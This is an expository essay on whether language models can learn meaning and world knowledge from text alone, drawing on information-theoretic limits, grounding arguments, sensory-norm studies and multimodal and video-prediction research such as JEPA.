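The ceiling can also be higher than any system could reach. Suppose speakers name the mug or the key in four cases out of five, and in the fifth say "the red one", which fits both equally well. The average uncertainty is 0.2 bits, for which Fano's inequality allows an accuracy of 97%. The best possible accuracy is 90%, because a system can only guess when it gets "the red one", and half of those guesses will be wrong on average.

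### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the ceiling using artificial languages with ten meanings. Some symbols always had the same meaning, and others could have any of the ten, depending on context. Small neural networks that saw only the symbols did better in languages with more fixed-meaning symbols, and always stayed below the ceiling.

The natural-language test used Mandarin, in which speakers can drop a pronoun that the listener can infer. Someone may ask "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?" The data were 904,996 short television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either spoken or dropped. About 20% of the pronouns were dropped. The task was to identify which of 12 classes the pronoun belonged to, using only the subtitle.

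Cheng and Cotterell ran the subtitles through six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (learned weights), three of them text-only and three also trained on images. For each model, they used a sample of 50,000 sentences to train small networks to predict the pronoun from the hidden states at the last token. A simple baseline, which reads off the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. None of the models did considerably better, and all stayed below the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

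The gap between 0.85 and the ceiling doesn't measure how much a larger model could improve. The ceiling seems to come from a calculation that reduces each sentence to one of 13 forms, the 12 pronouns and "dropped". Anyone who saw only those forms would have to make the same guess for every dropped pronoun. To reach 94%, that guess would have to be right about 70% of the time, but guessing "I" would be right only about 25% of the time. So for a reader who sees only the 13 forms, most of the gap exists because Fano's inequality gives a loose bound.

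The models, however, read whole sentences, which may contain other clues. For example, a question without a subject is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". The ceiling for whole sentences could therefore be higher than 0.94. The small improvement over the baseline suggests that such clues were weak, or that these models and the networks reading them missed the clues. Cheng and Cotterell tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and they say the best current models might come closer to the ceiling.

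The models trained on images had no advantage here because they did not see the television scene. A model may have learned from millions of pictures what chewing gum looks like, but it can't tell from the subtitle who is supposed to have some.

The colour test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips and a listener tries to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They gave the same six models the description without the chips and tested how often the target colour could be located to within a distance of 0.2, in a colour space with three dimensions that each run from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling on this success rate was 0.70, and all the models stayed below it. A description such as "darkish red" covers many shades, but it was enough for the listener, who only had to tell the target from two other chips.

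This ceiling of 0.70 is less secure than the one for a finite set of meanings, and is better read as a rough estimate than as a proven limit. Fano's inequality requires separate categories, so the proof assigns each colour to the nearest of a set of reference points and assumes that any guess within the tolerance falls in the correct category. That assumption fails near a boundary. On a line with reference points at 0 and 0.4, a true value of 0.19 belongs to the first and a guess of 0.21 to the second, although the two are only 0.02 apart. Cheng and Cotterell also had to estimate the remaining uncertainty with a classifier built on the models' features, because there were too many descriptions to count. If the classifier missed information in the words, the estimated ceiling would be too low.

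### What the ceiling covers

The theorem concerns what a speaker intends on one occasion. It does not limit what a system can know about mugs, keys or television. What a system can know about such things is the subject of a well-known thought experiment, in which an octopus overhears messages but never sees the world they describe.

Cheng and Cotterell extend their conclusion to learning, arguing that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn." But training text seldom consists of isolated utterances. A line of dialogue in a novel comes with a description of the room and the remark it answers, which are both part of the context $C$ as they define it. A model that reads the whole passage has some of that context, so the ceiling for the line alone does not apply. The argument is stronger for text that never records its situation, such as the subtitles.

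They also leave out multi-turn conversations, in which a listener can ask "which red one?", and leave for later work how much added context would raise the ceiling.

### Context that arrives as text

Chat systems rarely work from a single message. With each new message, the software normally sends the model the earlier turns of the conversation, often with standing instructions from the company that runs the service. If the user attaches a document, the software adds its text to the prompt, or searches it and adds the passages that seem relevant. Memory features save notes from past sessions and insert some of them into later prompts.

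If $T$ is all this added text, the uncertainty that remains is

$$H(M \mid U, T) = H(M \mid U) - I(M; T \mid U)$$

and the ceiling rises with every bit that $T$ contributes. Suppose the user wrote "I can't find my key" two messages before asking about "the red one". That sentence supplies most of the missing bit, while a 50-page manual for the coffee machine supplies none of it.

Context of this kind also saves the user effort. A mechanic's service log of 100,000 characters would take nearly three hours to type at ten characters a second, but it can be attached in moments. With the log in the prompt, the user can describe a job to the model as "same as yesterday", much as they would to a colleague.

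A model given more text may not make good use of it. Scheibner and colleagues (2026) found, encouragingly, that the models they tested predicted text better with up to about 10,000 characters of context. But those measurements are averages over every character in a document, so a model could improve its average by picking up the topic and style, yet overlook the one sentence that shows which object the user means. Cheng and Cotterell cite research from 2023 and 2024, before current systems, in which models trained only to predict text did worse than people at working out what a speaker implies or takes for granted.

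Even a model that uses its prompt perfectly may have a different context from the user's. The user may be thinking of something on her desk, or of a conversation the memory feature did not save, while the prompt contains an old file she has forgotten. She will leave out whatever seems obvious to her, and the model can recover it only if it is in the prompt.

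## Can a system learn about the world from text alone?

A system can't know which red object a user wants unless something in its input indicates it, because that is a fact about one person at one moment. But a model that reads enough text will come across general facts, such as that a mug can break on a stone floor, because many people have seen this happen and written about it. Critics doubt that reading about such facts amounts to knowing them, or that text contains enough of them.

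Critics of learning from text alone differ in how much they claim. The strongest claim is that text gives a system no grounded knowledge, meaning knowledge that links words to what they refer to through perception or action. A weaker claim is that text teaches too little about certain kinds of things, such as how objects move or what they are like to handle. Some critics say only that learning from text is inefficient, because a machine needs vastly more text than a child needs experience.

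### Words that lead only to other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. Scholars have deciphered lost scripts with little more to go on, but Harnad points out that they already had a language and some experience of the world. A learner with neither would go from entry to entry without ever finding out what the characters refer to.

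Harnad proposes tying some words to categories that the system can recognise with its senses. Once perception has fixed the meanings of those words, descriptions can supply the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will know a zebra on first seeing one. *Language writ large* (2025) applies the argument to ChatGPT, which he says lacks this grounding completely. He suggests that some of its apparent coherence may come from constraints inherent in human language at scale.

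The best-known version of the argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts replying itself. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

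Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions behind them. Those intentions mostly concern things outside language. They argue that a system can't learn this relation from training text alone, because the text contains only the expressions, but that it might if its data also contained some link to the world.

The bear story has not held up as a prediction of behaviour. Current chatbots readily suggest ways to fend off a bear with sticks. Their training text includes what hikers and hunters wrote, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages, and many current systems have also trained on images. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is harder to test, because if meaning requires a link to something outside language, a text-only system lacks it no matter how good its advice is. Text often explains what a speaker wanted ("she asked him to shut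 the window because she was cold"), but Bender and Koller could reply that the explanation is just more text.

Ellie Pavlick, in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), proposes empirically comparing the concepts a model forms from text with those of a system that also perceives. If researchers find no measurable difference, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand. If they find one, data from people can show which system's concepts are closer to human ones.

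Browning and LeCun argue in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that language represents separate objects, their properties and their relations very well, but is poor at representing irregular shapes, motion and the brushwork of a painting. Reading a score differs from hearing a recording, and neither gives anyone the skill to play the piece. Images have limits too, since none can show an alternative such as "either Picasso or Twombly".

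Browning and LeCun grant that language models gain some real understanding. A question usually has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a system that must keep predicting the right one has to learn something about jokes or logic puzzles. But they call this understanding shallow, because the system acquires "a small part of human knowledge through a tiny bottleneck". They conclude that more training on language alone would never bring it close to human intelligence.

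Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a language model could remember roughly a paragraph, and that it could explain long division but not do it. Scheibner and colleagues found that newer models use much longer passages. The point about scores and recordings doesn't depend on the model. If a critic's review of a painting never mentions how thick the paint is, no reader can learn that from the review.

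### A four-year-old's bytes

LeCun's comparison between a child and a text corpus tries to put a number on this. In its recent form, a large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each:

$$3 \times 10^{13} \times 3 = 9 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or $5.8 \times 10^7$ seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, then

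$$5.8 \times 10^{7} \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

The two totals are nearly equal in this version of the comparison, but not in others. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records a 2024 version in which the child was far ahead, and Le (2025) puts the child's lead at a factor of 50 in *Model Distillation*, a blogger's notes on the argument. LeCun used yet another rate for the optic nerve in a Newsweek interview quoted in the blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*.

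| Version | Text (bytes) | Optic nerves (megabytes a second) | Child's total (bytes) | Child's total divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | 20 | $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 58 |
| Newsweek interview | $10^{14}$ | 1 | $5.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.6 |
| Recent form | $9 \times 10^{13}$ | 2 | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.3 |

Most of the change comes from the figure for the optic nerve. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked the figure of 20 megabytes a second and found a source that gave 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. Zheng and Meister's estimate of the nerve's capacity, 100 megabits a second, would put two eyes at 25 megabytes a second. The child's total is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 25, not counting the uncertainty about how much of it is information.

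Before the revision, LeCun's estimate gave the child 50 times as much data, so he could argue that text contained too little. With equal totals, he has to argue that the child learned more from the same number of bytes because they came from watching the world. But the child also differs from a language model in having a brain shaped by evolution and a body to try things out with, so the comparison can't show whether the data or the learner accounts for the difference.

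LeCun's examples of what machines still can't do have the same weakness. According to The Next Web, he cites the lack of fully self-driving cars and domestic robots. Self-driving systems learn largely from cameras and other sensors, so a shortage of images can't be holding them back.

Byte counts also overstate the amount of information. A 3-byte token takes 24 bits to store, but Zhong and colleagues measured only about 3.7 bits of information per token in short stories. At that rate, the 30 trillion tokens carry about 14 terabytes, less than a sixth of the original figure. The child's total would shrink too, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, but nobody has a comparable measurement for it.

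LeCun answers, as Le records, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a system hides part of its data from itself and learns to predict that part from the rest. The mutual information between the two parts limits what it can learn this way. In a string of random digits, this is zero, because the visible digits are no help in predicting the hidden ones. In a video of a mug rolling off a table, the early frames largely determine the later ones, and a learner that predicts the later frames well must have learned something about falling.

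So the redundancy of video doesn't count against it as training data. But text is redundant too, which is why next-word prediction works, and some redundancy teaches very little. An hour of footage of a blank wall is highly predictable, but a model would soon have nothing more to learn from it, as with the periodic automaton that Finzi and colleagues' models learned quickly. The usefulness of data depends on which regularities they contain, and for video these include how solid objects move, which people seldom put into words.

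Text can convey more about the world than its byte count suggests, because its writers have already observed the world and summarized what they saw. Lex Fridman raised this objection with LeCun on the podcast, suggesting that language is already heavily compressed. A sentence such as "glass shatters but rubber bounces" sums up more breakages than any four-year-old has seen. LeCun replied that language only approximates people's perceptions and mental models, and doesn't contain enough information to build a model of how the world changes.

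We should expect gaps in the written record because, as Piantadosi and colleagues argued, efficient speakers leave out what their listeners already know. Everyone who has poured water knows how it behaves, so few people describe it. Text is likely to contain the least detail about what all its readers learned as small children, and the most about what they might not know, such as the date of a battle.

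### Knowing about colour without seeing it

A child who is blind from birth receives none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation but still develops ordinary human intelligence, so visual data can't be necessary for it. Touch, hearing and movement also supply information, which his calculation leaves out.

The cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have studied what blind people know about sight. In *There's More to "Sparkle" than Meets the Eye* (2019), they asked people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, including verbs of looking, such as "peek", and verbs describing light, such as "shimmer". Adults blind from birth gave nearly the same judgements as sighted adults.

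The philosopher John Locke thought that a person born blind might memorise facts about colour but would never understand it. *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, found something close to the reverse. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they understood how colour works. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour, but not necessarily two cars, and they gave similar explanations for this. They also made similar predictions about the colours of objects they had never come across.

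This fits the idea that text omits the obvious. Sighted people have little reason to tell each other that bananas are yellow. They more often mention colour when it signals something, such as that fruit is ripe or that a driver should stop. A listener can build an understanding of colour from many such remarks.

The comparison with a text-only model is imperfect because a blind person has handled bananas and stood at the roadside, so language only has to fill in for one missing sense. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* that touch and internal sensations can carry over to visual knowledge, so it is hard to say how much of blind people's visual knowledge comes from language. Knowing about colour also doesn't enable anyone to recognise it. Someone who knows why stop signs are red still has to see a red jumper to pick it out of a drawer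 by its colour, and Harnad's grounding requires that sort of recognition.

### What text-trained models have picked up

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested what models trained only on text learn about places. They gave Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, tens of thousands of place names from around the world and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state.

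With the largest model, the probe explained about 91% of the variation in location for place names left out of the fitting. Similar probes recovered the death dates of historical figures and the release dates of films and books. The model was not trained on maps, although its training text surely included many coordinates and distances.

A probe could score well even if the model encodes little about where places are. If the hidden state for "Lyon" records only that Lyon is in France, the probe can place it in the middle of France and be roughly right. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out when fitting the probe. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance, which suggests that the score came partly from such shortcuts and partly from a representation of location that is consistent across countries. Accuracy was also much lower within New York City, where knowing the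 country doesn't help.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments across Six Modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were from text descriptions, such as a web colour code for a colour or a frequency for a tone. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six domains tested, which were pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. When the researchers mapped the models' ratings, they recovered the colour wheel, in which red shades through purple into blue, and the spiral musicians use to show how notes an octave apart resemble each other.

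This is good evidence that text conveys how sensations relate to one another. But the test favours text, because frequencies and colour codes describe those stimuli precisely, and people have written a lot about both. Some sensations, such as how heavy a wet coat feels, have no such code.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, studied a broader range of concepts, using about 4,400 English words that people had rated in two large surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant or easy to imagine they are. The other survey, the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, covers 39,707 words in all. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), 3,500 participants rated how strongly each word is associated with six kinds of perception, including touch and internal sensation,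 and with actions of five parts of the body.

Xu and colleagues gave language models the same instructions as the human raters and compared the answers. The models' ratings matched people's most closely for qualities that involve no particular sense, less closely for the senses, and least closely for bodily action. The group's 2023 preprint reports rank correlations for two versions of ChatGPT: GPT-3.5, trained on text, and GPT-4, also trained on images. A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the words in the same order as people did.

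| Ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental visualisation (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and bodily action (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the word is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Association with sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Association with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models exceeded 0.90 on ratings of how good or bad a word's meaning is. Because people disagree about such ratings, Xu and colleagues also compared individual runs of a model with individual people. GPT-3.5 agreed with a person at least as well as another person did on nearly all the ratings of emotion and salience, but on none of the ratings of the senses and bodily action. GPT-4 reached that level for four of the six senses and for the hand and arm.

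The results suggest that text yields less knowledge of some kinds, roughly those one would expect writers to leave out. A novelist will write that a character felt miserable but is unlikely to mention how much kicking a ball involves the torso. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note that current theories of human memory for meaning already include contributions from both language and the senses.

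The low scores don't prove that the information was missing from the text. Raters in the survey report how much they experience something through a given sense or part of the body, and a model has to answer as if it had senses and a body. A model may have the relevant facts and still misjudge how people use the scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports a study by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert in which further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantively improved models' performance. If training on a small sample of ratings helps with words outside it, the model probably had some of the knowledge already and had trouble expressing it.

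It is also unclear how much the images helped GPT-4. Xu and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5 on 18 kinds of rating and found that it improved more on those more closely related to sight, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was weaker when they substituted senses less related to sight. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways, and the visual ratings had the most room to improve because GPT-3.5 did so poorly on them. Marjieh and colleagues found no special improvement for colour in GPT-4, and its judgements were about as close to people's when it read a description of the colours as when it saw them.

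This evidence counts strongly against the critics' boldest claim, at least as a claim about knowledge. Models trained only on text learned where cities are and a good deal about the character of sensations. Bender and Koller can still say that such a model lacks meaning as they define it, but that is then a claim about their definition and no longer predicts what the model will get wrong.

### Do text and images lead to the same place?

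Harnad's dictionary example works only if a web of relations between words could fit any set of things. That would be true if the web were perfectly regular. Suppose someone knew only that twelve colours form an evenly spaced circle and which ones are neighbours. They could rotate the circle by one step, mistaking each colour for the next, and nothing they knew would reveal the error. Real colours are less regular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so a rotated circle would no longer match what people say about light and dark. With enough such irregularities, only one way of matching words to things may fit.

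*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as models improve, those trained on text and those trained on images represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because text and images are both products of the same world. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent the same things as similar, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. The best pairs of models shared about 16%, and language models that were better at predicting text tended to score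 higher. The researchers leave open whether 16% reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences that remain unexplained. They also accept that some things don't carry over between pictures and text. For example, a photograph can't convey a belief in freedom of speech, and reading about a total eclipse doesn't replace seeing one.

Two experiments from 2025 support a version of the hypothesis. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers took on a problem close to the octopus's. They tried to match images to words without any examples of correct pairs, using only the distances among the images and among the words. The matching worked for many small sets of categories, so the relations alone could determine which word went with which kind of image. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung found that telling a text-only model to imagine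 seeing a scene brought its hidden states closer to those of a vision model, and telling it to imagine hearing brought them closer to those of an audio model. The model had evidently learned some of what goes with sight and sound, though it didn't always use it.

Work from 2026 has been less favourable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger networks can score higher on common similarity measures just because they are larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Text and image models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

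In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test with far larger collections of up to millions of items, and agreement fell substantially. Among a thousand varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a mug might be a teapot and a bowl, and a language model could pick the same ones. Among millions, they would be other mugs in similar light and from a similar angle, and captions rarely mention light or angle. The remaining agreement was mostly about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models didn't continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision.

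So a text-only model seems to represent the world much as models with visual input do at a coarse level, but to differ from them in the detail. This also limits the answer to Harnad, because relations among words may be enough to tell mugs from dogs, but probably not to tell one mug from another by the curve of its handle.

### How much text it takes

Even where text is enough in principle, a system needs a great deal of it to learn. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that by age five, a child in a talkative household has heard about 60 million words, and a child who hears little speech about 6 million. A literate 20-year-old may have reached 400 million. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at three-quarters of a word each, contains more than 22 trillion words, nearly 400,000 times what the five-year-old in the talkative household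 has heard.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model also learns contract law and organic chemistry. Frank adds that researchers tend to give models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with a lot of help. But he doubts that better tests would close the gap, since adults pass most of the models' tests after encountering far less language. When he wrote, models trained on human amounts of text produced little more than incoherent autocompletion.

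He considers three explanations, which may all be partly right. Evolution may have given children a head start, perhaps including some inborn understanding of objects and other people. The senses may help by showing children what words refer to. And adults talk with children about what is in front of them, often in simplified sentences, whereas a model in training can't ask questions and reads text that nobody addressed to it.

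LeCun's argument depends on the senses being the main reason children need less language than models do. But blind children learn to talk without sight, the largest source of sensory data in his calculation. This suggests that sight isn't essential, though these children still have their other senses and people to talk to. Frank also mentions TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that a language model wrote with a small child's vocabulary. Small models trained on it did surprisingly well without any senses, so at least part of models' inefficiency must come from the kind of text they are usually trained on.

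A richer channel does not automatically make learning easier, either. LeCun and colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to teach systems about the world by having them predict video. On the podcast, he called the attempts to reconstruct missing parts of images and video "a complete failure". In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun expressed surprise that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

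## What do images, sound and action add?

A photograph of a mug shows the exact curve of its handle, which few captions would mention. Many current systems accept photographs as well as text, and some accept sound and video. These inputs help only if such detail reaches the model and the model uses it.

### From pixels to positions in a sequence

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, one for each token. To add a photograph, software cuts it into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors, and another small network converts those into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The converted vectors join the sequence alongside those for the user's question. Through attention, the model can use the vectors for the patches that show a handle when it computes the vector for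 the word "handle".

A photograph of 336 by 336 pixels can be cut into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If a model represents each patch and each text token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, the photograph occupies 576 positions and about 2.4 million numbers. The caption "a red mug and a key on a wooden table" occupies about ten positions and 41,000 numbers.

As with hidden states, counting the numbers overstates the information. Each pixel has three colour values of 8 bits, so the photograph contains at most

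$$336 \times 336 \times 3 \times 8 \approx 2.7 \text{ million bits}$$

and the data processing inequality prevents the vectors from holding more about the scene than that. The true amount is smaller because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a test in which a language model compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size. At that rate, this one would come to about 1.2 million bits. The caption, at 1 bit per character, carries about 37.

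Much of the difference is detail that nobody will ask about, such as the grain of the table. An image generator can draw a realistic picture from a caption and a little extra information. Xie and Alanwar report rates as low as 0.003 bits per pixel, which would be about 340 bits for this photograph. But the generator makes up a plausible shape for the mug's handle, which may not match the real one, so the caption is enough for someone who wants to know what is on the table, but not for someone who needs to know whether the mug will hang from a particular hook.

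### Details that models have but do not use

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. Such models often fail at fine visual comparisons even when their internal representations contain the relevant details. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures to a lack of names for the things being compared. In their tests, models matched corresponding parts of objects, artificial shapes and faces much better when the things to be matched had names.

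A model can use the word "handle" to match the handles of two mugs. It has no such word for an irregular blob, and Shahgir and colleagues found that models then fell back on unreliable and partly invented descriptions. Further training on the task improved performance without the need for names, so the visual detail had reached the model, but the model had not learned to use it.

Xie and Alanwar review several similar failures. Vision-language models have had trouble telling whether two circles overlap. In a study of three models and twelve sets of questions about images, a large share of the answers stayed the same even when the researchers blurred the images completely. This is partly a flaw in the tests, since a model that answers "yellow" to every question about a banana will usually be right.

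The same problem occurs with sound. One test used 2,000 artificial clips in which the words contradicted the voice, such as a young adult's voice saying "I am an elderly adult." When asked about the voice, twelve audio models gave the answer that matched it only 6 to 31% of the time, and 64% of their answers followed the words. Encoders built for speech recognition, which only need to identify the words, lost some of the information about the voice. Other information about the voice reached the language model but did not affect the answer.

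To measure how models weigh two sources, Xie and Alanwar asked six vision-language models to locate a marker on a ruler. The image showed the marker more or less blurred, and a sentence gave a range for its position. In some trials the two disagreed slightly. An ideal observer would trust each source according to its reliability. If the typical error is $\sigma_I$ for the image and $\sigma_T$ for the text, the image should get the weight

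$$w_I = \frac{1/\sigma_I^2}{1/\sigma_I^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}$$

so an image that is typically off by 1 centimetre should get a weight of 0.8 against a sentence that is off by 2.

All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but most adjusted too little. For every 0.1 rise in the ideal weight, the models' weight rose by 0.02 to 0.1, or by 0.01 to 0.08 under a stricter calculation that treats every position in the stated range as equally likely. Between 39% and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

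An image can sometimes override a model's prior knowledge. When Xie and Alanwar recoloured familiar objects, such as making a banana purple, the models reported the colour in the picture 64 to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered that rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems may handle such conflicts better.

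Robots can fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the words. Xie and Alanwar ran simulated tests of OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so the robot could tell which one to pursue only from the instruction. When they swapped in an instruction for another goal, the robot carried it out 97% of the time. In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects during training. There the robot almost never followed a swapped instruction and instead did the task that went with the arrangement.

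In that second set, the instruction added no information beyond what the model could already see in the scene, so training did not push the model to use it. Xie and Alanwar suspect that image questions have the reverse problem, with the words predicting the answer so well that a model has little need for the image. But their results don't hold for every model. A second robot model, trained differently, followed the swapped instructions 28% of the time in the same scenes and completed neither task 42% of the time.

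They also tried to make the robot ignore its instructions by painting a square in the corner of every training image, in a colour that identified the task. The robot never learned to use the square, apparently because it could already follow instructions. An extra channel that only repeats what another one supplies may therefore add nothing, and developers who want a model to use pictures need training examples that it can't get right from the words alone.

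### How names shape perception

Names can also help people see. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener share. The number is short, and each person fills in the entry from their own experience. Learning the codebook changes what people notice. At six months, babies can tell apart speech sounds from many languages, but by twelve months they have mostly lost this ability for sounds their own language doesn't distinguish. At the same age, they form categories of objects more readily when an adult names the examples.

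The effect continues in adults. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two blues apart faster when the two have different names. The advantage disappears if they do a verbal task at the same time, which suggests that the words influence them as they look. Several replications have not supported the popular claim that the effect is stronger in the right half of the visual field.

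Putting what we see into words can also cause a loss of detail. People who describe a face are afterwards worse at picking it out of a line-up. In a large replication, describing a face seen in a video reduced correct identifications by 4 percentage points when people did it immediately after watching, and by 16 points when they did it 20 minutes later.

Shahgir and colleagues found something similar in models, which compared things well when a word was available and badly when none was. Language may therefore organise perception as well as narrow it, by marking which differences matter to other speakers. But a system can learn to see without language. Xie and Alanwar report that vision encoders trained only on images can match or beat those trained on images with captions, even on tests of answering questions about pictures.

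It is less clear whether training on images makes a model better at text-only tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on words for the senses, but training on images gave no advantage in Cheng and Cotterell's pronoun test. A fair test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same text, adding images to the training of only one, and then question both in words.

There is better evidence that images help a system link words to things. Xie and Alanwar mention a model that learned which words went with which objects from 61 hours of video and sound recorded by a camera on one child's head. It could also recognise new examples of those objects. Harnad thought a learner would need this kind of link, and the model learned it from very little data.

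### Predicting video without drawing it

LeCun's proposal for using video starts from the failure of pixel prediction. Suppose a ball reaches a fork and rolls left or right equally often. A system trained to predict a single next frame with the least squared error at each pixel will predict the average of the two outcomes, which is a faint ball on each side. Real scenes contain far more such uncertainties. In the talk reported by The Next Web, LeCun said that when a camera pans across a room, no system can know what will come into view.

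His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The system hides part of a video clip and predicts a description of the hidden part in numbers, without trying to draw it. An encoder $E$ turns the visible part $x$ into vectors. A second encoder $E'$ processes the whole clip $y$, and a predictor $P$ tries to produce the vectors that $E'$ gives for the hidden regions. Training reduces the distance between the two:

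$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x)) - E'(y)_{\text{hidden}} \rVert$$

The encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the path of each droplet when a bottle falls, and keep the fact that the bottle falls.

The system could reduce the error to zero without learning anything by giving every clip the same vectors. Meta's video versions of JEPA guard against this by making $E'$ a slowly updated average of past versions of $E$, and by never adjusting $E'$ directly to reduce the error.

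*World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, gives results for V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on over a million hours of internet video. The model correctly classified 77.3% of clips in a test where motion matters more than objects, such as telling pushing from lifting. When it predicted a cook's next action in kitchen videos, the right action was among its top five guesses about 40% of the time.

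The researchers then gave the system some experience of movement. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes further training on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms, after which the system could predict how a movement would change the scene. This makes it a world model in LeCun's sense. He defined the term, as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports, as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action:

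$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Such a system can plan by encoding a picture of the goal, predicting the outcomes of many possible movements, and carrying out the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. It then takes a new picture and plans again. V-JEPA 2 used this method to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Xie and Alanwar report success rates of 65 to 80%, depending on the object.

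These results show that a machine can learn something useful about how objects move without any words, but not that it learns as a child does. A million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and people had to supply the robot's intermediate goals. Moving one object on a table is also much less than a child can do.

Xie and Alanwar discuss mimic-video, a robot system that uses a video generator instead of a vision-language model and needed about a tenth as much training data. Modern video generators avoid blurring possible futures into an average by picking one at random, much as a language model picks one next token. The mimic-video result supports LeCun's view that video teaches things about movement that captioned pictures don't, but it weakens his objection to generating the pixels.

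LeCun left Meta to pursue this work at a new company, AMI, which has raised over $1 billion. He said in Paris that AMI's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. The Next Web reports this without test scores, so it is hard to tell how far AMI has advanced beyond V-JEPA 2. LeCun expects the first uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines.

### What acting adds to watching

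Suppose a film shows someone opening a door, always by pulling two levers together. A viewer can't tell which lever opens the door, and more footage or a sharper picture won't help. Someone in the room could find out by pulling one of them. If each lever was equally likely to be the right one, that pull would supply the one bit of information the film lacks.

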